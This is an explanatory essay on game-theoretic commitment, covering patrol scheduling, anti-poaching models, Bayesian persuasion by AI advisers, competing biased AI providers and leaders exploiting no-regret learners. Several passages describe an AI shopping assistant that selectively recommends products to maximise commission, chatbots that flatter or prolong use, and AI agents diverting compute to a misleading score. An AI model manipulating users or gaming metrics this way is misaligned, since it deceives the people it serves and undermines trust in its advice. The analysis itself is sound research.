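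The experiment was too short to test that expectation. Two officers patrolled for at most two hours a day, and Delle Fave and colleagues say that riders could not have learned the pattern in that time. In their simulations, riders know the probabilities and evade the fare whenever the expected fine is below the $1.50 ticket price. On one simulated line, about 80 percent of riders evaded the fare under random patrols, compared with 11 percent under fixed game-theoretic schedules that ran without interruption. The field experiment is good evidence that the schedules made better use of officers' time, but it did not test this much larger predicted effect on riders.

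### Why designers replaced the perfectly rational attacker

The defender's best commitment in the terminal game makes the attacker indifferent between the terminals. The defender loses only 1.5 if the attacker then chooses the side terminal, but an average of 2 if attackers choose each terminal half the time. Guarding the main terminal 76 percent of the time leads attackers who never make mistakes to choose the side terminal, but it has little effect on attackers who misjudge small differences.

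PROTECT therefore treats the attacker as imperfect, using quantal response. Let U(i) be the attacker's expected payoff from target i. The probability that the attacker chooses it is

q(i) = e^(λU(i)) / Σ e^(λU(j)),

where the sum covers every target j. The number λ measures how precisely the attacker responds to payoffs. At zero, every target is equally likely, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one.

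If the guard spends 76 percent of the time at the main terminal, the attacker's payoffs are 0.44 there and 0.52 at the side terminal. Under the formula with λ = 1.5, the attacker still picks the main terminal 47 percent of the time, and the defender loses 1.93. The best coverage of the main terminal for this λ is about 86 percent. The payoffs are then −0.16 and 0.72, and the attacker picks the main terminal only 21 percent of the time.

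| Guard's time at main terminal | Loss if the attacker is perfectly rational | Loss if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 86% | 1.72 | 1.65 |

Allowing for mistakes thus saves the defender 0.35 if the attacker makes them, and costs 0.22 if the attacker does not.

The Coast Guard had no record of attacks from which to estimate λ. An and colleagues found that, with Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose almost at random and one with λ = 4 would concentrate on a single target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the developers considered all values between 0.5 and 4. They chose 1.5 because it gave the defender the best average result over that range, which makes it a cautious choice rather than an estimate of how precisely terrorists choose.

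The evidence that the model describes people comes from the laboratory. An and colleagues report an online game in which each participant played an attacker choosing one of eight targets, which a defender protected with three guards. Participants saw all the payoffs and the exact probability that a guard was at each target. They started with $8, and each point they won or lost was worth ten cents. For each of seven sets of payoffs, the researchers compared five defender strategies, with 40 attackers facing each strategy.

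The quantal response strategy gave the defender a higher average payoff than the one based on perfect rationality in all seven sets, and the difference was statistically significant in five. It also did better in all seven sets than a strategy that allowed for small errors and biased probability estimates, and that difference was significant in three. A strategy based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, did significantly worse than the quantal response strategy in every set.

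Kraus reports that models of imperfect attackers helped the defender whether novices or security experts played the attackers. These experiments are good evidence about how people choose when they can read the odds on a screen, but real attackers have to estimate the odds by watching the defender, which adds different errors.

### Poachers, and models that learn from data

Poachers leave snares behind, so researchers can check predictions about their behaviour. PAWS predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching and plans their patrols. Its first version, in 2014, used a form of quantal response. Kong, Wang and colleagues report in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) that a more elaborate behavioural model proved brittle in practice, and that a set of decision trees learned from patrol records was faster and more accurate.

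In the first field test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda where the program predicted poaching. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91 percent of past months, according to Perrault and colleagues. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the test had no control group. In a longer test in the same park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where predicted risk was high as where it was low.

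Xu and colleagues then ran trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and did not tell the rangers which ones the program rated as risky. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre squares where rangers found signs of poaching. The numbers in brackets give these squares per 100 km of patrol, calculated from the reported distances.

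| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (8.4) | 5 of 21 (15.7) | 2 of 10 (15.9) |
| Murchison, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (8.6) | 7 of 34 (8.4) | 1 of 13 (2.2) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (13.5) | 5 of 40 (4.5) | 0 of 36 (0) |

The program ranked the areas correctly every time when the results are measured by square, which Xu and colleagues do because the program makes one prediction per square. But the rangers in Murchison walked much farther in each high-risk square than in each low-risk one, perhaps because they expected poachers in similar places, and rangers find more snares when they search longer. In the first Murchison trial, the ranking reverses when the results are measured per kilometre walked. The first Srepok trial is more convincing because rangers walked similar distances in high-risk and low-risk squares,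 and the ranking holds on both measures. In a second Srepok trial, rangers found signs in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and again in none of the low-risk ones.

Srepok's rangers also removed more than a thousand snares in the first month, compared with the usual two or three hundred. This increase is harder to interpret because it is based on a single month and the rangers' recollection of normal months, and Xu and colleagues warn that staffing and patrol patterns change a great deal.

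All these trials tested whether the program could find poaching, not whether patrols reduced it. Confiscating more snares does not show that fewer animals are dying, because poachers who meet more patrols may move. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that patrols lower poaching in one square and raise the risk in neighbouring ones.

Kong and colleagues also tested a newer kind of model, which adjusts a simple forecast to capture links between neighbouring squares. On past records from two Ugandan parks, it beat the best alternative by 7 and 10 percent on a standard measure of how well a model picks out rare events. Its average scores were only 0.41 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, often matched or beat other neural networks.

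A shortage of useful data partly explains this. Some parks have 20 years of records, but the researchers train on three years at most, because changes in staffing, land use and the prices of wildlife products make older records a poor guide. They planned field trials in Uganda and Nigeria to test whether the better scores would help rangers.

### From attackers to users

A company can compute a commitment for its users the way the Coast Guard does for attackers, and can use the same formula to allow for users' mistakes. Suppose viewers in the feed game follow quantal response with λ = 10. If the company shows clips on 49 percent of evenings, viewers stay only 55 percent of the time, and the company earns 1.59 instead of the 2.49 it would earn from viewers who never err. Its best share of clips is about 32 percent, which earns it 2.27 and gives viewers 0.67 on average. Perfectly rational viewers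 facing 49 percent clips would get 0.51. If viewers err more often, with λ = 1.5, the best share falls to about 6 percent.

So viewers gain from being imprecise here, but a company could profit from customers' mistakes in other settings, for instance if they tend to overlook a cancellation fee.

The formula transfers to new settings more reliably than the laboratory results do. Kraus describes two games in which a software agent gave people truthful but incomplete information to influence their choices. In a game about choosing a road, an agent that used a form of quantal response did significantly better than one that assumed people were perfectly rational. In a game about running a sandwich business, it had no significant advantage. Kraus suspects this is because people find it easier to maximise money than a score based on travel time.

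Longer interactions are harder to predict. Kraus and her colleagues built several negotiating agents that followed an equilibrium strategy, and most did badly against people, who often rejected their selfish offers. Agents that learned from records of human play did better, but adapting them to a new setting or culture took a lot of new data and work. Kraus attributes the difficulty to negotiators making many choices, whereas an attacker makes only one. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour is more like the negotiator, and may also learn over many rounds, which can't happen when the person only chooses a target once.

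AI companies have far more data than any of these defenders. The Coast Guard had to pick λ from a range, and rangers in Murchison found poaching in just 38 squares over five months. A company with millions of users can run trials to measure directly how they respond. The history of PAWS suggests that such a company would rely more on learned predictions than on a formula for human error, and that old data become less useful as circumstances change.

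The other large difference is the leader's goal. The public wants attackers to lose, so a defender can use the attacker's payoff only to predict the next attack. A company that applies the same method to its users likewise considers their payoff only to predict whether they will stay. Delle Fave and colleagues could reasonably measure success by the number of people the officers caught. But a feed company that measured success by the number of long evenings would rate the half-and-half rule a success, even though it halves what viewers get.

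## How an AI adviser can lead by choosing what to reveal

Unlike a feed company, which leads by changing what users get, an AI adviser can leave a user's options unchanged and lead by choosing what to say about them. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each state of the world can often gain by influencing a receiver, even one who reasons perfectly and knows that the sender wants to influence her.

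### A shopping assistant that earns a commission

Their main example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers fit an AI shopping assistant. Suppose a product suits 30 percent of the users who ask about it. The assistant knows which users it suits, but the users don't. The assistant's maker earns a commission on every sale. A user gets a payoff of 1 for buying a product that suits them or skipping one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. So a user buys if they think the product is at least 50 percent likely to suit them.

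The assistant's best rule is to recommend the product whenever it suits the user, and also in three out of every seven cases when it does not. Out of 100 users, 30 get a good recommendation, 30 get a bad one, and the assistant tells the other 40 not to buy. A recommendation is right exactly half the time, which is just enough for users to follow it.

| Rule | Users who buy | Users who decide correctly |
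|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 70% |
| Full honesty | 30% | 100% |
| The assistant's best rule | 60% | 70% |

No recommendation rule can sell to more than 60 of every 100 users. Only 30 would get a product that suits them, and users would stop following recommendations if fewer than half of the buyers did.

Bayes' rule requires only that users' average belief that the product is right for them stay at the initial 30 percent. The assistant makes 40 percent of users certain that the product is wrong for them, which loses no sales because they would not have bought it anyway. It can then raise the other 60 percent of users to a 50 percent belief that the product is right for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal persuasion generally follows this pattern. A user who takes the action that is worst for the assistant is certain that it is the right one, and a user who remains uncertain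 is indifferent between two actions.

Users know this rule and respond to it correctly, yet they gain nothing from the advice, even though the assistant knows everything they want to know. They can't do worse than with no advice, because they could always ignore it. Users who wrongly assume the assistant is honest lack this protection. The assistant could recommend the product to all of them, and only 30 percent would decide correctly.

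Stricter users get more accurate advice but no more benefit. If users lose four times as much from a bad purchase as they gain from a good one, they buy only when they are at least 80 percent sure, so the assistant has to cut its bad recommendations from 30 to 7.5 per 100 users. Users then gain 30 units from the 30 good purchases and lose 30 from the bad ones, which again leaves them no better off than without advice.

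As in the feed game, all this depends on commitment. Without it, users would ignore the recommendations and sales would fall to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result after seeing it. Regular customers can partly check whether the assistant keeps to its rule, because half of what they buy on its advice should suit them.

Users can benefit from an adviser whose goals differ from theirs if the advice covers several related questions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an adviser who knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. If the answers are independent, the user does no better than with no advice. If they are related, advice on one question can reveal information about the others,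 which may limit how far the adviser can mislead the user. The user's score is still never more than 1.5 times what it would be without advice. In the paper's six-question example, it is 26 percent higher than without advice.

### When competing biases cancel

A user who can consult several advisers may do much better, but more advisers do not always mean more information. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes a mechanism that leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others. Collina and colleagues identified a condition under which competition does help the user. They assume that the competing providers' conversation rules form a Nash equilibrium, and they compare the user's payoff with what a perfectly aligned provider, whose payoffs are exactly the user's, could have achieved.

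No single provider has to be close to aligned. Instead, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs has to be close to the user's. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' payoffs. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of the k providers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

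w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every state of the facts.

Their example is the doctor whose medical models each favour one firm's drugs. Suppose there are two firms. The better drug for a patient is worth 0.5 to the doctor and the worse one 0.2. Each firm gets the doctor's payoff, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The payoffs for a patient who does better on drug A are:

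| | Doctor | Firm A | Firm B | Average of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The firms' average payoff is 0.2 above the doctor's for both drugs, so the condition holds exactly with c = −0.2. Both firms are heavily biased, but their biases cancel because each drug has only one maker.

Suppose half of all patients need each drug and the doctor can't tell which. If firm A's model is the only one available, it can stay silent. The doctor then might as well prescribe drug A to everyone, which gives the doctor 0.35 on average and firm A 0.75. When firm B enters the market, it can reveal which patients need drug B. That raises firm B's average payoff from 0.35 to 0.7 and the doctor's to 0.5, the most an aligned adviser could achieve.

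The general proof works the same way. Suppose the user does worse in equilibrium than with an aligned provider. Any provider could switch to the aligned provider's conversation rule, and the user would gain. Because the user's payoff is an average of the providers' payoffs plus a constant, at least one provider would gain too, so the starting point was not an equilibrium. If the condition holds only approximately, the user can lose up to 2ε.

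### Three theorems about competing providers

For this proof to work, the outcome has to be roughly the same whichever provider switches. Collina and colleagues ensure this in three ways.

The simplest assumption is that an aligned provider could teach the user which action is best, for example by sharing everything it knows. A user who talks to all the providers then gets at least the aligned payoff minus 2ε in every equilibrium.

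A second theorem needs the user to learn only roughly how good each action is, but it assumes that the user reports honest beliefs throughout the conversation and chooses by quantal response. It also assumes that the user's information and the providers' are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Besides 2ε, the user loses something through errors in estimating payoffs and through not always choosing the best action. The estimation errors are a serious limitation. For a choice between two actions, the paper's formulas guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth, with 95 percent probability, only after 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Estimates may become that accurate far sooner in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

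The third theorem makes no assumptions about how much a user can learn from a conversation. The user evaluates all the providers and then relies only on the best one, as an employer might after a trial period. In every equilibrium, the user gets at least what an aligned provider could have achieved, minus 2ε. This is the most useful of the three results for real markets because people do choose one product after a trial.

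All three theorems assume that providers take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose payoff is the sum of theirs. If each chooses what to reveal as if they were the judge's only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the lawyer reveals just enough to win as many acquittals as possible. The judge listens to both and decides correctly two-thirds of the time, which is no better than with no evidence.

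### Experiments with films, ethics and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models comes closer to a person's judgements than the best single model. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person stood in for the user and scored 1,000 scenarios. The providers' models were 100 versions of that model with reworded instructions. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the target was each film's average human rating. The weighted average's error was about 71 percent lower than the best single model's, or 75 percent lower if the weights did not have to add up to 1.

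The third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. Weighted combinations of models again matched individual people better than the best single model, and the fit generally improved with more models.

These results show that a weighted average can be much closer to a person's views than any of its components, but are weak evidence about companies. The 100 providers in the first two tests differed only in their instructions, and none had anything to sell. The researchers also measured average error, whereas the theorems require a small error for every action and every state.

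The film test also casts doubt on one reason for expecting the condition to hold. Collina and colleagues prove that if providers' payoffs vary randomly and independently around the user's, a plain average will be close to the user's payoffs with enough providers. With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires 415 providers. But on MovieLens, the plain average did worse than the best single version, even with 100 versions. Independent errors would largely have cancelled out, so the models probably had some errors in common.

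The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six providers, in which the user picks the best one. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, although it sometimes equalled it. Adding a second provider usually brought a significant improvement. When providers took turns improving their rules, about a quarter of the groups in the film example reached a better equilibrium than the worst one. The simulations show how conservative the bound is, but not whether real companies behave like the providers in the model.

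### When every provider has the same bias

The drug firms' biases cancel only when the doctor chooses between drugs. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which for a mild illness is worth 0.55, compared with 0.5 for drug A. Neither firm earns anything extra when no drug is prescribed, so the firms' average for that option is also 0.55, compared with 0.7 for drug A. So the firms on average prefer drug A, while the doctor prefers no drug. With equal weights, the smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the theorems guarantee only that the doctor loses no more than 0.2. The doctor might still hear the truth from firm B, which prefers no prescription to one for its rival's drug.

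Profit from longer use is a more serious problem because no provider has a reason to argue for shorter use. Suppose each provider's payoff is the user's payoff, plus b for every hour of use, plus a bias of its own. Adding providers may help the individual biases cancel, but every weighted average of the payoffs still includes b for every hour. Chatbots trained on user approval could also share a tendency to flatter. A shared bias is harmless only if it adds the same amount to the payoff of every action, because the constant c then absorbs it.

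Competition may do little to help users in such a market. Suppose two shopping assistants both earn from every sale, whichever one the user consults. If both use the rule that sells to 60 percent of users, neither can gain by changing it, because no rule sells more. Users still decide correctly only 70 percent of the time, the same as with one assistant or none.

Full honesty by both assistants is also an equilibrium, because if one started to mislead users, they would rely on the other. The theorems rule out bad equilibria when the condition holds. Otherwise, a good equilibrium may still exist, but providers have no particular reason to reach it. In this example, the assistants sell twice as much in the bad equilibrium as in the honest one. If each starts with the rule it would use as the only assistant, as the providers in the simulations did, neither will change it.

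One provider with the opposite bias can be enough to restore the condition. A chatbot that depends on advertising earns more from longer use, while a company that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the extra computing without charging more. If the first has a bias of 0.2 per hour and the second a bias of −0.1, the biases cancel when the first gets a weight of one third and the second two thirds. It is unclear whether companies with flat fees want shorter use, since heavy users may be more likely to renew.

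Market prices can also restrain a bias that all AI systems share. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work to pursue a misleading score. As useful AI work becomes scarcer, each remaining unit adds more to profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This works because the agents also value profit, so it would not protect users from a bias that comes from profit itself.

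### Competing to be the adviser

The two assistants would behave differently if only the one the user picks earned the commission. Suppose each has half of the market and sells to 60 percent of its users, so each makes 30 sales per 100 users in the market. If one becomes slightly more honest, it attracts every user and makes almost 60 sales. Its rival can then do the same, and neither has a reason to stop until both are fully honest. The user's payoff is still far from any average of the assistants' payoffs, so the convex-hull condition is not necessary for good advice, although it is sufficient.

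Competition of this kind works only if users can tell which assistant is more honest before they choose. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a case where they can't. A software agent collects recommendations for its user from competing platforms, which can exaggerate how well their items fit. The agent learns an item's true value only after the user has chosen it. If the agent takes all descriptions at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit and the agent chooses at random.

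An agent can do better by recording how much each platform has exaggerated and discounting its future claims. In simulated markets with 16 platforms, users whose agents did this ended up with an average payoff 0.048 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if they had stayed with their original platform. Users were still behind after 64 of the 4,096 rounds, and about a third were worse off at the end. In a simulated market based on Amazon products, the records reduced the harm from exaggeration, but users did not clearly do better than on their original platform.

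Zheng and colleagues also find that the number of interactions needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms, because the agent has to learn how far to trust each one. Having more providers makes their biases more likely to cancel out, as Collina and colleagues argue, but it also gives users more to check.

### One rule for everyone, or one for each user

The model so far has one user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims and finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can use a different conversation rule for each user.

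Suppose two providers know a fact that would help two users. The first provider wants the first user to learn it, but cares twice as much about keeping the second user uninformed. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each provider must use the same rule for everyone, telling one user means telling both, so both providers stay silent and neither user learns anything. If providers can personalize, each informs the user it wants to inform, and both users learn the fact.

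The theorem for personalized models requires that each provider's payoff splits into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user. Under these conditions, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned provider that has only the information all providers share. A new user with unusual preferences can weaken this guarantee for the others if everyone gets the same rule, but not if the models are personalized. A bias that all providers share is still a problem, because it appears in every part.

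Although personalization removes one obstacle to honest advice, it worsens another by making the adviser's commitment harder to observe. The theorem assumes that each user knows the rules that apply to her, but users with personal rules can't learn them by comparing experiences.

The researchers tested these conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of more models matched the groups' answers better, but some groups remained harder to match. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest. The error for the hardest groups was 5 to 20 percent above the average.

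### How similar real models are

Researchers have measured the mistakes of AI models more than the aims of their makers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

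Part of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, which has nothing to do with shared bias. There is also evidence that some pairs of models fail together more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on ten benchmarks. A measure of shared failure averaged 0.167 for the least diverse fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse fifth. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore choose a model that differs as much as possible from the first.

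However, models that make different mistakes may still serve the same aim. Two companies can build very different models and both profit from longer conversations. To test the convex-hull condition in a real market, researchers would need to know how each company's profit depends on what its users do, which outsiders can seldom see.

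## What a leader can gain from users who learn by trial and error

The followers discussed so far knew the leader's rule, or at least the odds, and responded at once. Most users of a feed or a chatbot know neither. They try something, notice how well it goes, and do more of what works. A leader who understands this process can influence what users learn and sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value.

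### Three standards for a learner

Over many rounds, a *no-regret learner* does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. A viewer is a no-regret learner if, after a few years, she is about as well off as if she had always stayed all evening or always left early, whichever was better.

A *mean-based learner* rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's.

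A *no-swap-regret learner* passes a stricter test than the no-regret learner. The viewer would not have done much better by staying on all the evenings when she left early, or by leaving early on all the evenings when she stayed.

The exact definitions come from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019). In a game of T rounds, r(i, t) is the reward the learner would get from action i on round t, and i(t) is the action the learner chose on that round.

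- Regret is the largest value, over all single actions i, of the sum of r(i, t) − r(i(t), t) over all rounds. A learner is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero.
- A learner is mean-based if it picks action i with probability at most γ whenever i's total so far is more than γT below that of another action. The number γ must shrink towards zero as T grows.
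- A swap rule π replaces each action i, wherever the learner chose it, with another action π(i). Swap regret is the largest value, over all swap rules, of the sum of r(π(i(t)), t) − r(i(t), t). A learner is no-swap-regret if this also grows more slowly than T in expectation.

One common learning rule, exponential weights, multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for every unit of payoff the action would have earned, and picks actions in proportion to their weights. If the factor is two and the totals are 3 and 1, the weights are 8 and 2, so the learner picks the first action 80 percent of the time. This is the quantal response formula applied to past totals instead of expected payoffs. With a suitable factor, exponential weights is both mean-based and no-regret, but not every mean-based learner is no-regret. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) constructs one that picks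 the wrong action on almost every round when payoffs alternate.

### What the leader can secure by repetition

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can earn an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. This requires only that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mixture of its other actions. The leader plays its best commitment on every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best response. A learner that kept choosing something else would build up regret, so it has to settle on that response.

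The leader does not have to announce anything or be believed, because the learner relies only on its own record. But learning can take a long time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that for exponential weights, with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n). In the feed game, with clips on 49 percent of evenings, a viewer who always leaves early loses only 0.02 per evening. The bound rules out such behaviour only after about 6,900 evenings, or 19 years. With clips on 40 percent of evenings, the loss is 0.2 and 70 evenings are enough.

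Deng and colleagues show that a leader who varies its play over time still cannot get noticeably more than the Stackelberg value in three cases: when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, when the learner has no swap regret, and when a no-regret learner has only two actions. The feed game falls under the last case, so the company cannot average more than 2.5 against no-regret viewers, however it schedules its feeds.

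The company can, however, reach 2.5 without randomizing. Suppose it shows long videos for 500 evenings and clips for the next 500, and the viewer always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far. After the first half, staying has a total of 500 and leaving early has none. Each evening of clips then adds one unit to the total for leaving early, which catches up only at the end, so the viewer stays throughout. The company averages 2.5 and the viewer 0.5, the same as under the half-and-half rule. A viewer who switched to leaving early as soon as the clips began would have averaged 1.

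### A game where the leader beats the Stackelberg value

The leader can do better when the learner has three actions. The following game is from Deng and colleagues, except that 0.01 replaces a small number that depends on γ. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

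Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −5 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 990 | 0 |

The leader earns an average of 0.99 per round. Playing Top for 500 rounds earns it nothing but leaves Mid with a total payoff of −500 for the learner. Mid is the learner's best action throughout the second half, but its total takes all 500 of those rounds to get back to zero.

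The learner ends with a total of zero. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned it zero, so it has no regret. It would have earned the same if the leader had played its Stackelberg strategy of half Top and half Bottom, so the leader's gain of an extra 990 units does not leave the learner worse off. Durmann and Kleber confirm this for mean-based learners in general, whose regret in this game grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

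The learner could have earned 495 more by playing Mid instead of Right in the last 495 rounds. But a leader who expected the learner to play Mid would not have switched to Bottom, so the learner could not have counted on the extra 495.

The 0.99 figure also depends on a learner who reacts to the smallest difference in totals. A learner using exponential weights, tuned for 1,000 rounds by Hartline's formula, shifts so gradually that it often plays Right in the first half, and the leader loses 2 each time. As a result, the leader averages only about 0.2 per round. The theorem's gain of about 1 per round requires a much longer game.

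### How a learner can protect itself

This plan fails against a no-swap-regret learner. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it has played. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid soon looks better than Right. The learner then moves to Mid, and the leader gets −2 per round.

The general proof uses the same idea. If the learner has almost no swap regret, each action it chose was close to a best response to the mixture of moves the leader made on the rounds where the learner chose that action. The leader therefore cannot have averaged much more than the Stackelberg value on those rounds. Since this holds for every action, it also holds for the whole game.

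In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove that low swap regret is necessary to keep a leader from earning much more than the Stackelberg value. If a learning rule can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which a leader can earn a total of R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over all rounds.

The protection may come slowly when a mistake hurts the follower only slightly but benefits the leader a lot. In one of Hartline's examples, the follower loses, say, 0.01 per round by choosing Left, and the leader gains 1. A follower whose average regret has fallen to 0.01 may still choose Left every round, so the leader can still earn 1 per round, even though the Stackelberg value is 0.

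The simpler defence of forgetting the distant past can fail, even though the leader's plan relies on Mid's old losses. In an example from *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), the learner has low regret over every stretch of rounds because it keeps shifting towards whatever currently pays more. The leader repeatedly waits until the learner has settled on one action and then changes its own. This earns the leader 1/2 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3. The learner averages 1/2, as it would against the leader's Stackelberg strategy, so here too the leader gains without making the learner worse off.

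Low swap regret may not protect users from manipulation when a leader has several followers. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) describes two learners who each want to match the leader's action, while the leader gains whenever the learners' actions differ. The leader can manipulate them jointly even though neither has swap regret. A company whose feed has millions of viewers could have similar opportunities if it gains from how their choices combine.

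### A seller who takes almost everything

Learning buyers can do much worse than the learner in the three-column game. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round. Half of all buyers value the item at 0.25, a quarter at 0.50 and a quarter at 1. A fixed price of 0.25, 0.50 or 1 earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round, and no other fixed price earns more.

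Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for 600 days and then sets the price at 1 for the next 600 days. The buyers are mean-based, so they keep buying as long as buying has a better overall record than not buying.

| Value to buyer | Share of buyers | Days they buy | Total paid | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

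The seller earns an average of 400 per buyer, compared with 300 from a fixed price. Buyers gain 150 on average, which is half of what they would gain at a fixed price of 0.25 and the same as at a fixed price of 0.50.

The average buyer values 1,200 items at 600 in total. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options can collect nearly all of that. Each option starts as a bargain and later becomes overpriced. The seller times these changes so that buyers purchase in every round but gain almost nothing overall. The scheme works whatever the buyers' values are.

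These buyers have no regret either, since neither always buying nor never buying would have left them better off at the prices they faced. But regret compares a learner's choices only with other choices against the same sequence of prices, and the seller chose that sequence. A no-regret guarantee therefore does not prevent the seller from lowering what the best fixed action can earn, as this scheme does. In the three-column game, by contrast, the learner loses nothing, because the best fixed action earns zero against both the leader's plan and its Stackelberg strategy.

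The theorem about learners with two actions does not cover this example, because the buyer has eight strategies. Buyers only choose whether to buy, but the seller does not know a buyer's value, so a strategy is a plan for whether to buy at each of the three possible values.

Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule that defeats the scheme. A buyer who values the item at 0.50 would have gained 200 by copying the buyers who value it at 0.25, who stopped after day 800. The rule therefore ensures that buyers also have no regret relative to acting as if their value were lower. If buyers use this rule, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

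Mansour and colleagues studied such private information more generally. They found that low swap regret for each possible value separately is not sufficient, and proposed a stronger condition that is sufficient. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) identifies a condition called no profile swap regret that is necessary and sufficient in a wide class of games.

A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, and *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* notes that real buyers may well follow this rule. It limits the damage but does not eliminate it. In the same example, the seller can demand bids of 0.50 for the first 400 days and accept 0.25 after that, with buyers paying what they bid. Buyers who value the item at 1 keep bidding 0.50 until the end, because that bid has the higher total payoff so far. The seller earns 350 per buyer.

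*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites contract settings in which both the leader and the learner do better when the learner uses a rule that the leader can manipulate.

### How difficult the planning is

To plan against a mean-based learner, a leader only needs to track the total payoff for each of the learner's actions. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the coordinates of a point, which the leader's actions move. The learner's choice depends on which region the point is in. The leader wants to move the point along the most profitable path, but Deng and colleagues left open how to find that path.

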